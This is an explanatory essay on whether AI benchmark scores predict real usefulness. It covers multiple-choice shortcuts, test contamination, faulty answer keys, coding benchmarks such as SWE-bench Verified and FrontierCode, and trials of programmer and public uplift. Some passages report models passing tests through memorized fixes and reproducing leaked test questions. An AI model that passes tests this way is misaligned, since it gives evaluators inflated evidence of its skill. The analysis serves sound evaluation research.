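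A model finds many more clues in the answer options when it is trained to look for them. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. A language model wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and these seem to differ from the right answers in ways that a program can learn.

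In medical tests, clues in the answer options can be hard to separate from medical knowledge. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports that a Gemini model correctly answered 35.6% of Persian medical questions from the four options alone, and 46.8% of those on medical ethics. Phrases such as "informed consent" gave away the right answer, while an option to withhold information from a patient was plainly wrong. The model does in some sense know the principles of medical ethics, but these questions don't test the harder skill of noticing that a case raises an ethical problem.

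A model that can pick the right answer from the options alone may not rely on the same clues when it also sees the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 models on 820 commonsense questions designed to expose those that rely too heavily on the options. None of the models did so when shown the full question. Options-only scores are best read as a sign of how much a test could be exploited, not as an amount to subtract from a model's score.

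### Taking the options away

The obvious remedy is to hide the options and have the model write its own answer. Chandak and colleagues then have a second model compare that answer with the one in the key. This is easier than judging an answer without the key, and even small models do it well. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they measured how closely several grading methods agreed with a rule-based checker, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A small model that compared answers with the key scored 0.97, a much larger model that judged answers without the key scored 0.72, and ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26. When multiple choice was wrong, it had usually given credit to a model that could not produce the answer without seeing the options.

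Chandak and colleagues also had the model judge each option separately as true or false, much as in a select-all test. The average score was almost right, at about 50% against 52%, but agreement on individual questions was only 0.43. A format can therefore give a nearly correct overall score while still crediting the wrong questions.

Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, fell by more than 20% when the answer options were removed, and the best model tested then got 60%. Guessing could account for much of the fall. A model that can produce 60% of the answers unaided would score 70% if it guessed blindly among four options on the rest, or 80% if it could always rule out two of them.

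Many multiple-choice questions don't work as free-answer questions, because they make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is...?") or have several acceptable answers. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions, and those that remained were more often about science and mathematics. The researchers did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

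### Answers from memory

Researchers can find out how much contamination raises scores by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing results. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), commissioning 1,205 new problems called GSM1k. They checked that people found the new problems about as hard as the originals. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones.

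Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and those more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to drop further. The best models of the time did almost as well as before. Even Phi-2, a small model that dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so memorization had inflated its score but it could still solve problems it hadn't seen.

The best recent measurement is in *VeRA*, by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026). They had a language model turn each problem into a short program that generates new versions with different numbers and names and calculates their answers. They tested 16 models, mostly from 2025, on GSM8K and on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school contest. They also used Beyond-AIME, a set of problems at least as hard as AIME's but much less widely circulated.

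| Problems | Original version | New versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME contests, and their scores fell twice as much on the contest that had been public longer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the original problems. This is probably right, but some of the new versions are also harder. One original problem involves colouring the corners of an octagon, and its new version uses a 12-sided figure, which requires checking more cases. Gemini 3 Pro solved the original but missed some cases in the new version. The steady scores on Beyond-AIME suggest that added difficulty is not the main explanation. However, each AIME contest has only 30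 problems, so a few harder versions could lower the average by several points.

The same team found no such fall on GPQA-Diamond, where the average was 79.27% on the original questions and 79.42% on the new versions. This is only mildly reassuring for GPQA, because language models had to check the answers, which no program can calculate, and the new versions kept the multiple-choice format.

*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) uses questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored four to five points lower on the 2025 exam than on exams from 2019 to 2024. Open models did not, so the 2025 exam was probably no harder.

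Some models can recite test questions. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four open models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. They counted another question from the test as leaked only if a model then wrote it out in full, with its options and correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test and 34.6% of GPQA, or about 155 of its 448 questions. Two of the other models reproduced almost nothing except a few coding problems and some questions that a model could construct from nearly identical ones.

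Qin and colleagues then counted every answer to a leaked question as wrong. The models' average scores over 20 benchmarks fell by 1.3 to 16.6 points, and ERNIE dropped from first place to last. This adjustment is harsh because it assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked question without having seen it. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%, which is surely too low for a modern model on grade-school arithmetic. *LeakScale* (2026) points out that a question can appear in the training data without changing how the model answers it.

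Controlled experiments can directly measure how much a model gains from seeing test questions in training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained very small models on text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. The gains disappeared when the problems were reworded or their numbers changed. Larger models may also improve on test questions they weren't trained on. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues trained models on reworded equivalents of test questions, which the usual filters miss because the text doesn't match. Scores also rose on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks, which suggests that the models hadn't become noticeably better at the subject.

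### Faults that lower scores

When the answer key is wrong, a model that knows the right answer loses the point. The best-known case is MMLU, which Gema, Leang and colleagues checked by hand in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). Fourteen experts reviewed 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects. The team estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions had errors, but in virology 57% of the sample did. About a third of the sampled virology questions had the wrong answer in the key. One answer marked correct, for example, recommended sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. The questions with wrong keys were often simple, which suggests that something went wrong when the designers copied them from a textbook.

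Even a virologist who knew every correct answer would have lost about a third of the marks because of flawed questions. When Gema and colleagues counted only the sound questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's virology score rose from 60% to 91%, and the other leading models' scores rose by similar amounts. Anyone relying on the original scores would have badly underestimated what these models knew about viruses.

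Newer and harder tests also contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed 668 of its questions as correct and repaired another 1,143. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version. Errors also spread when designers reuse old questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro into later benchmarks.

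Models also lose marks when questions are badly worded. Balepur and colleagues checked 12 benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 84% on the rest. The faulty questions may also have been harder in other ways, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

Grading programs also introduce errors. A common program for GSM8K takes the last number in a response as the answer, so a model can lose the mark if it gives the right answer and then adds a remark containing another number. The program's default settings also cut off some models before they had finished reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text).

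That limit is a simple case of weak elicitation. Readers can rarely tell how thorough the elicitation was, because only 13% of the documents examined in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) report an elicitation budget. Refusals also lower scores. A model trained to decline questions about dangerous pathogens will get them wrong however much it knows. A score well below 25% on four-option questions can be a sign of refusals, because a model that only lacked the knowledge should still get about a quarter right by guessing.

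Errors that raise a test score can offset errors that lower it. Suppose a model knows 70% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random, while the answer key is wrong on 10% of the questions. Guessing alone would raise the score to 77.5%, but the wrong answers in the key bring it down to 70.5%. The two errors happen to nearly cancel, so correcting only the key would make the score a less accurate measure of what the model knows.

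### Do the faults affect all models alike?

A common reply is that these faults matter little for comparisons. *Lie to Me* (2026), which studied 12 models using questions from MMLU and GPQA, argues that errors in the answer key are constant and do not affect relative results, because every model faces the same questions.

The reply is correct for blind guessing. If two models have the same g, the gap between their scores is (1 − g) times the gap in what they know. With four options, a 10-point difference in knowledge becomes an expected 7.5-point difference in score, and the order stays the same. Balepur and colleagues found something similar for other faults. The ranking of their ten models did not change when they removed either all the questions with shortcuts or all those they had found online.

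Other results count against it. Removing badly written questions moved some of the same ten models by up to two places, more than chance would explain. Chandak and colleagues found significant changes in rank when models had to write their own answers. Moritz Hardt, who defends benchmarks mainly for their rankings, co-wrote that paper. Contamination is the clearest exception because its effect depends on what each developer put into the training data. On the new versions of AIME 2024, GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, twice the average drop.

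The changes in rank on MMLU are weaker evidence than they look. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology after Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions, but only 43 questions were left, and one question separated first from fifth. Neither ranking shows which of the leading models is better.

Many faults can be repaired, sometimes cheaply. Cheng and colleagues spent about $100 turning all 1,319 GSM8K problems into programs that can generate new versions indefinitely. Experts checked 220 of the team's contest problems and found no errors. But the method works only where a program can calculate the answer, and other repairs have introduced new faults. One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an atomic number changes, and the answer key lists "zero". The language model that wrote the extra wrong options added "does not change", which is also correct. When Balepur and colleagues asked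 GPT-5.2 to fix the writing errors in TruthfulQA, it introduced a new error into 56% of the questions.

### What a flawless question leaves out

Suppose a question has none of these faults. It describes a traveller who has returned from Ghana with a fever, gives the blood results and asks for the diagnosis. The model has never seen the question, is given no options and answers correctly for the right reasons. This is good evidence that the model can diagnose this disease from a complete description.

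But the question writer has already done much of the work by choosing which facts to include. A doctor would have had to ask about recent travel, order the blood test and decide that the patient's sore knee didn't matter. The question writer also made sure that the facts were true and enough to answer the question.

A test question also needs an answer that someone can check. Chandak and colleagues note that their method does not suit translation, summarising or proving theorems, where many responses can be good. In much professional work, nobody has the answer in advance, and part of the skill is knowing when to trust a result. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP tests factual knowledge related to biological threats, and that the capability to cause harm may also depend on other skills, such as interpreting images and using tools.

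Outside the test, a model can often search the literature, run a calculation or ask the user for a missing fact. If it does these things well, its test score may understate how useful it is.

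## Does code that passes its tests help real software work?

Coding tests avoid the main weakness of multiple-choice questions, because the model has to write a program and the grader runs it. A program that passes works at least on the tested inputs. Professional programmers need more from code than that, which is partly why test designers have moved since 2021 from short functions to changes in real software.

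### Short functions and pass@k

OpenAI published the benchmark HumanEval with the paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It consists of 164 short Python problems that its designers wrote by hand, each asking for a single function. Earlier tests mostly compared a model's code with a reference solution, which makes little sense because two programs that look quite different can do the same job. HumanEval instead runs the code and counts a solution as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, according to *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (2024).

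A model can give a different answer each time it sees the same problem. The usual score, pass@k, is therefore the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. An evaluator could generate exactly k answers and see whether any of them passes, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. It is steadier to generate a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

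C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices in which every answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem and three are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible choices contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

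The same ten answers therefore score poorly at k = 1 and very well at k = 5. The higher score matters only to someone who can tell which of the five answers is right. HumanEval's hidden tests identify correct answers automatically, but a programmer without such tests would have to check each answer, which could take longer than writing the function.

Passing HumanEval's tests, about eight per problem, doesn't guarantee that a function is correct. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that adding more tests lowered nearly all scores, by up to 19.3% at k = 1 and up to 28.9% at k = 100. Many answers that had counted as correct contained bugs that the original tests missed.

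By late 2023, a system built on GPT-4 had already reached 90.2% on HumanEval at k = 1, as *L2MAC* (2023) reports. A model that solves nine in ten of these problems can clearly write short functions, but HumanEval leaves out the other work that goes into a real programming task. Programmers rarely get a request as precise as a HumanEval problem. They might be told only that exports fail for some customers, and then have to find the cause in a large body of existing code, which may already contain a function that does part of what they need. The fix should follow the project's style and come with documentation and new tests, and then a colleague reviews it and may send it back.

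### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, addressed one of these omissions by having the model work in a real code base. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and work on it together. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. Someone had already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers then merged into the official code.

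The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, or set of code changes. A grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, which the model never sees. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passed before and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else those tests cover. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

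Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair or unclear. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems:

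- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A model could fix the bug perfectly and still fail for calling its function something else.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the model had not been asked to do. One pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematics function. The problem described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
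- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that its model had difficulty solving, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of them can be solved fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A gain of two or three points at that level is very weak evidence of greater programming skill.

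The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Gemini did so for one problem given only its ID number. This shows that the models had seen some of the problems. But OpenAI published only selected examples, with no count for each model, so the results don't show how many points the models gained from it.

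The two faults also interact. A test that requires a name the problem doesn't state is nearly impossible to pass honestly, but a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem didn't mention, along with the software version that introduced it.

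OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An audit led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

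Some people, including Epoch AI, still run SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems and labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its benchmark database page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

Even if the tests were repaired, code that passed them could still fail a human review. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined this gap twice. In 2025 its own staff reviewed patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for 18 large tasks, for which the human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines. METR's preliminary finding was that AI agents could often get the core of the job right but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules.

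The second study was larger and used real maintainers. METR (2026) recruited two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 issues. All but 31 of the AI patches had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and they weren't told which patches came from people.

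The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. Maintainers disagree about style, and standards change, so METR treated 68% as the most that any author could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

The models' adjusted merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below their automatic test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

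Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as needlessly long code or disregard for the project's conventions. Others were more serious because the patch broke other code or did not fix the problem. The reasons varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were about style. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models by the maintainers' standards, which test scores do not measure.

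METR made the study easier for the models by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, but harder by giving each model only one attempt. A human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompts would fix many of the quality problems. A patch that needs ten minutes of tidying is still valuable to a maintainer, though less so than one that is ready to merge.

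METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automatic tests. It checked this with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a good patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit suggests that tests wrongly reject good patches more often on the hardest problems, where weaker models would probably have failed anyway. If METR had tested stronger models, more of the patches it counted as failures might have been good. That would narrow the gap a little but not change what the maintainers thought of the patches that passed.

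The newest model in the study dates from 2025. METR saw weak signs that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that led the field at release.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, because the model is supposed to work out what the maintainer wants from the code and the project's guidelines.

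Hidden tests check that the patch works, as in SWE-bench. The grader also runs the model's own new tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there would not have caught the bug. Other checks limit which files and how many lines the patch may change. A language model judges style against criteria the maintainer wrote. Another language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the patch uses, to avoid the `get_annotation` problem.

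The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and a patch that passes them all gets a weighted share of the points.

In one task, the model has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer had decided that this flaw should block the code from being merged.

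Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and asks for larger changes. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a competent programmer would infer. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code, the model should fix both. It can be hard to distinguish requirements that a programmer could reasonably infer from unfair hidden ones, and OpenAI's complaint about SWE-bench Verified was that its tests enforced the unfair kind. Cognition relies on the maintainers' judgement and several rounds of review to avoid this.

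At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score is the share of patches that clear every blocker multiplied by the average mark those patches get, so the share a maintainer would merge could be well above it. If Fable 5.2's successful patches averaged 80%, for example, about 61% of all its patches would have cleared the blockers.

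That reading depends on the written criteria matching what maintainers would decide if they saw the patch. METR made that comparison for SWE-bench Verified. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily audit them. Epoch AI's database page on the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, labels it "Not enough info".

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised its coding model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. SWE-2 ranked third on that version among the eight models that Cognition later compared, but it scored 23.9% and ranked sixth on version 2.0. It is somewhat reassuring that Cognition published such an unflattering result, but people who chose SWE-2 because of its earlier score may have overestimated the model.

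### Do programmers get more done?

Whether a maintainer would merge a patch is a better sign of its usefulness than whether it passes tests, but neither measures how much more productive AI makes programmers. Early evidence on productivity was encouraging. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, were 56% faster. Other laboratory trials also found gains. In field studies, AI tools raised output measures such as lines of code and pull requests by 14% to 51%, though programmers can also raise these numbers by writing longer code or splitting one change into several.

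*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that benchmark scores are informative. In the study, 243 programmers worked with seven language models of varying strength, through either chat or a tool that completes code as the programmer types. Programmers were more productive with the models that scored higher on benchmarks. This supports using scores to choose between models, at least when the scores are far apart.

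However, productivity gains were not proportional to differences in benchmark scores with either kind of tool. One likely reason is that programmers have to read and check a suggestion whether or not it is correct, so a better model doesn't save them that time. A better model may also gain its extra points on problems that the programmer could already solve quickly.

#### METR's 2025 trial

Small tasks suit AI tools because everything relevant fits into the request. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which METR tested AI tools on ordinary work instead. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real issues they wanted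 to resolve, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

When they could use AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free to use other tools or none. They recorded how long each issue took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. The researchers measured the effect as the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one, adjusted for how long the developers had expected each issue to take.

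The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had predicted it would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast savings of almost 40%. The developers predicted reasonably well how long individual issues would take, so their mistake was about AI's effect rather than about judging time in general. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence, even when many people answer.

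Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to the code they did accept. Some said the AI lacked tacit knowledge of the project, the practical know-how that people pick up by working on something and find hard to write down. A developer who has made 1,500 changes to a project has a lot of this knowledge, which issue descriptions don't contain.

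The best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Someone who used those scores to predict how much the models would help with real issues would have expected them to save a lot of time. METR's later work with maintainers makes the slowdown less surprising, since much of the code that passed automatic tests would have needed more work before anyone could merge it.

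The trial's sixteen programmers were a small and unusual sample. They knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI little to add, and the projects had strict standards. More than half had never used Cursor. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial is strong evidence that a high-scoring model can fail to help skilled people, but it provides little evidence about the average programmer.

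#### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial again randomized individual tasks, more than 800 in all. Its 57 developers included ten from the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
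| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took the returning developers about 82 minutes with it. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the new results, taken at face value, are compatible with no effect.

METR does not think these results should be taken at face value, because the developers had come to rely on AI too much for the experiment to work. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out the tasks on which AI saves the most time makes the measured saving too small. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious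 work.

The timing was unreliable too. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and then could not say how long the first task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

METR concludes that AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, and by more than its estimates suggest, but that the data can't show by how much. This seems right, because the estimates for the returning developers moved from a clear slowdown to a probable saving, and the known biases mostly make savings look smaller. The refusals don't prove that AI saved time, since developers in the first trial also liked tools that were slowing them down. The 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and shouldn't be used to describe current ones.

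More recently, Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged into Codex, its own coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours. Every change had been good enough to merge, which passing tests does not guarantee. However, the evidence is limited because the time estimates came from AI models, there was no comparison group, and programmers at a company that builds coding agents are probably unusually good at using them.

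A new trial would have to find developers willing to work without AI. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. It is also considering a return to fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding back tasks where AI helps most. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would solve this problem too, but it would make recruitment harder because the developers who gain most from AI would be the least likely to risk working without it.

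## Do people using a high-scoring model at a computer do better?

The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. People with less expertise should have more to gain, since a model may know far more than they do. Three studies have tested this on work that people can finish at a computer: exam questions, decisions about when to see a doctor, and hard biology questions. Each study also tested models without a user, so their results can be compared with those of the people using them.

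### Exam questions turned into conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement by chatting with a model. To avoid faulty questions, they used the error labels from Gema and colleagues' review of MMLU and did a second check of their own.

The main study had 650 online workers. Each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They earned $5, plus ten cents for each right answer. The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times without a user.

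Evaluators often run MMLU by making the model reply with a single letter. Scores from that method differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points. When researchers let the model answer freely and then extracted its choice, the difference fell to 10 points. So about half of the original difference came from the single-letter format rather than from the users.

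Those figures are for whole subjects. On individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was only about 0.45, so one explains about a fifth of the variation in the other. If users had been as accurate as the model on every question, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even with so few users per question. The model's accuracy correlated even less, at about 0.26, with how much users improved on their unaided answers.

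The chatbots did help. Some workers tried each question alone before they could chat, and after chatting they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who started with 50% right would end up with 72% right.

But the stronger model's lead was much smaller when people used it. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. Its users beat Llama's users by 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 if they tried the question first. The lead shrank partly because Llama made more mistakes and people caught some of them. Mozannar and colleagues saw a similar pattern among programmers.

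Only 34% of the conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user restating the question almost word for word, the model answering and the user submitting that answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which users got a question wrong that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. In 36% of these, the model gave the right answer but the user didn't submit it. In the rest, the model gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out a fact that a mathematics problem needed.

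Users also sometimes reached the right answer to a question that the model alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of those conversations, the model gave the right answer, apparently because of how the user had asked. GPT-4o sorted all these conversations into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

### Members of the public with medical symptoms

The workers in ChatBench had a complete exam question in front of them. People who feel ill have to work out what to ask. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this situation with 1,298 adults in the UK. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

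Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to decide what mattered.

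The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, each of which supplied 600 answers. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as right if at least one was on the doctors' list.

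Without users, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. Chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, so uplift on that part of the task was about zero. They were significantly worse at naming conditions, so uplift there was negative. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did, which fits the "more than 40 percent" in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

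| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model names one while talking to a user | Relevant conditions per user's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

The three models rank in a different order in each column. Command R+ did worst alone and mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Many of the differences in the last two columns are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that the model that does best alone is the best one to give to the public.

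The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with users, compared with 95% when tested alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 users gave only part of the information at first, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later.

Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in similar terms. According to Science News, one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised getting help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. Following that advice could have been fatal.

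The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Fewer than 34.5% of users' answers included one, so users took up the right suggestion at most about half the time. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were right. Of the conditions users put in their answers, 39% were right, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

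The fall from 95% to under 35% may exaggerate how much accuracy was lost when people used the model. A longer list of conditions is more likely to contain a match, and users named only 1.3 on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because people wrote the answers in both groups. However, the participants weren't ill and earned a flat £2.25. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or panic.

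#### Exam scores and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models mostly scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people using them did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users were right.

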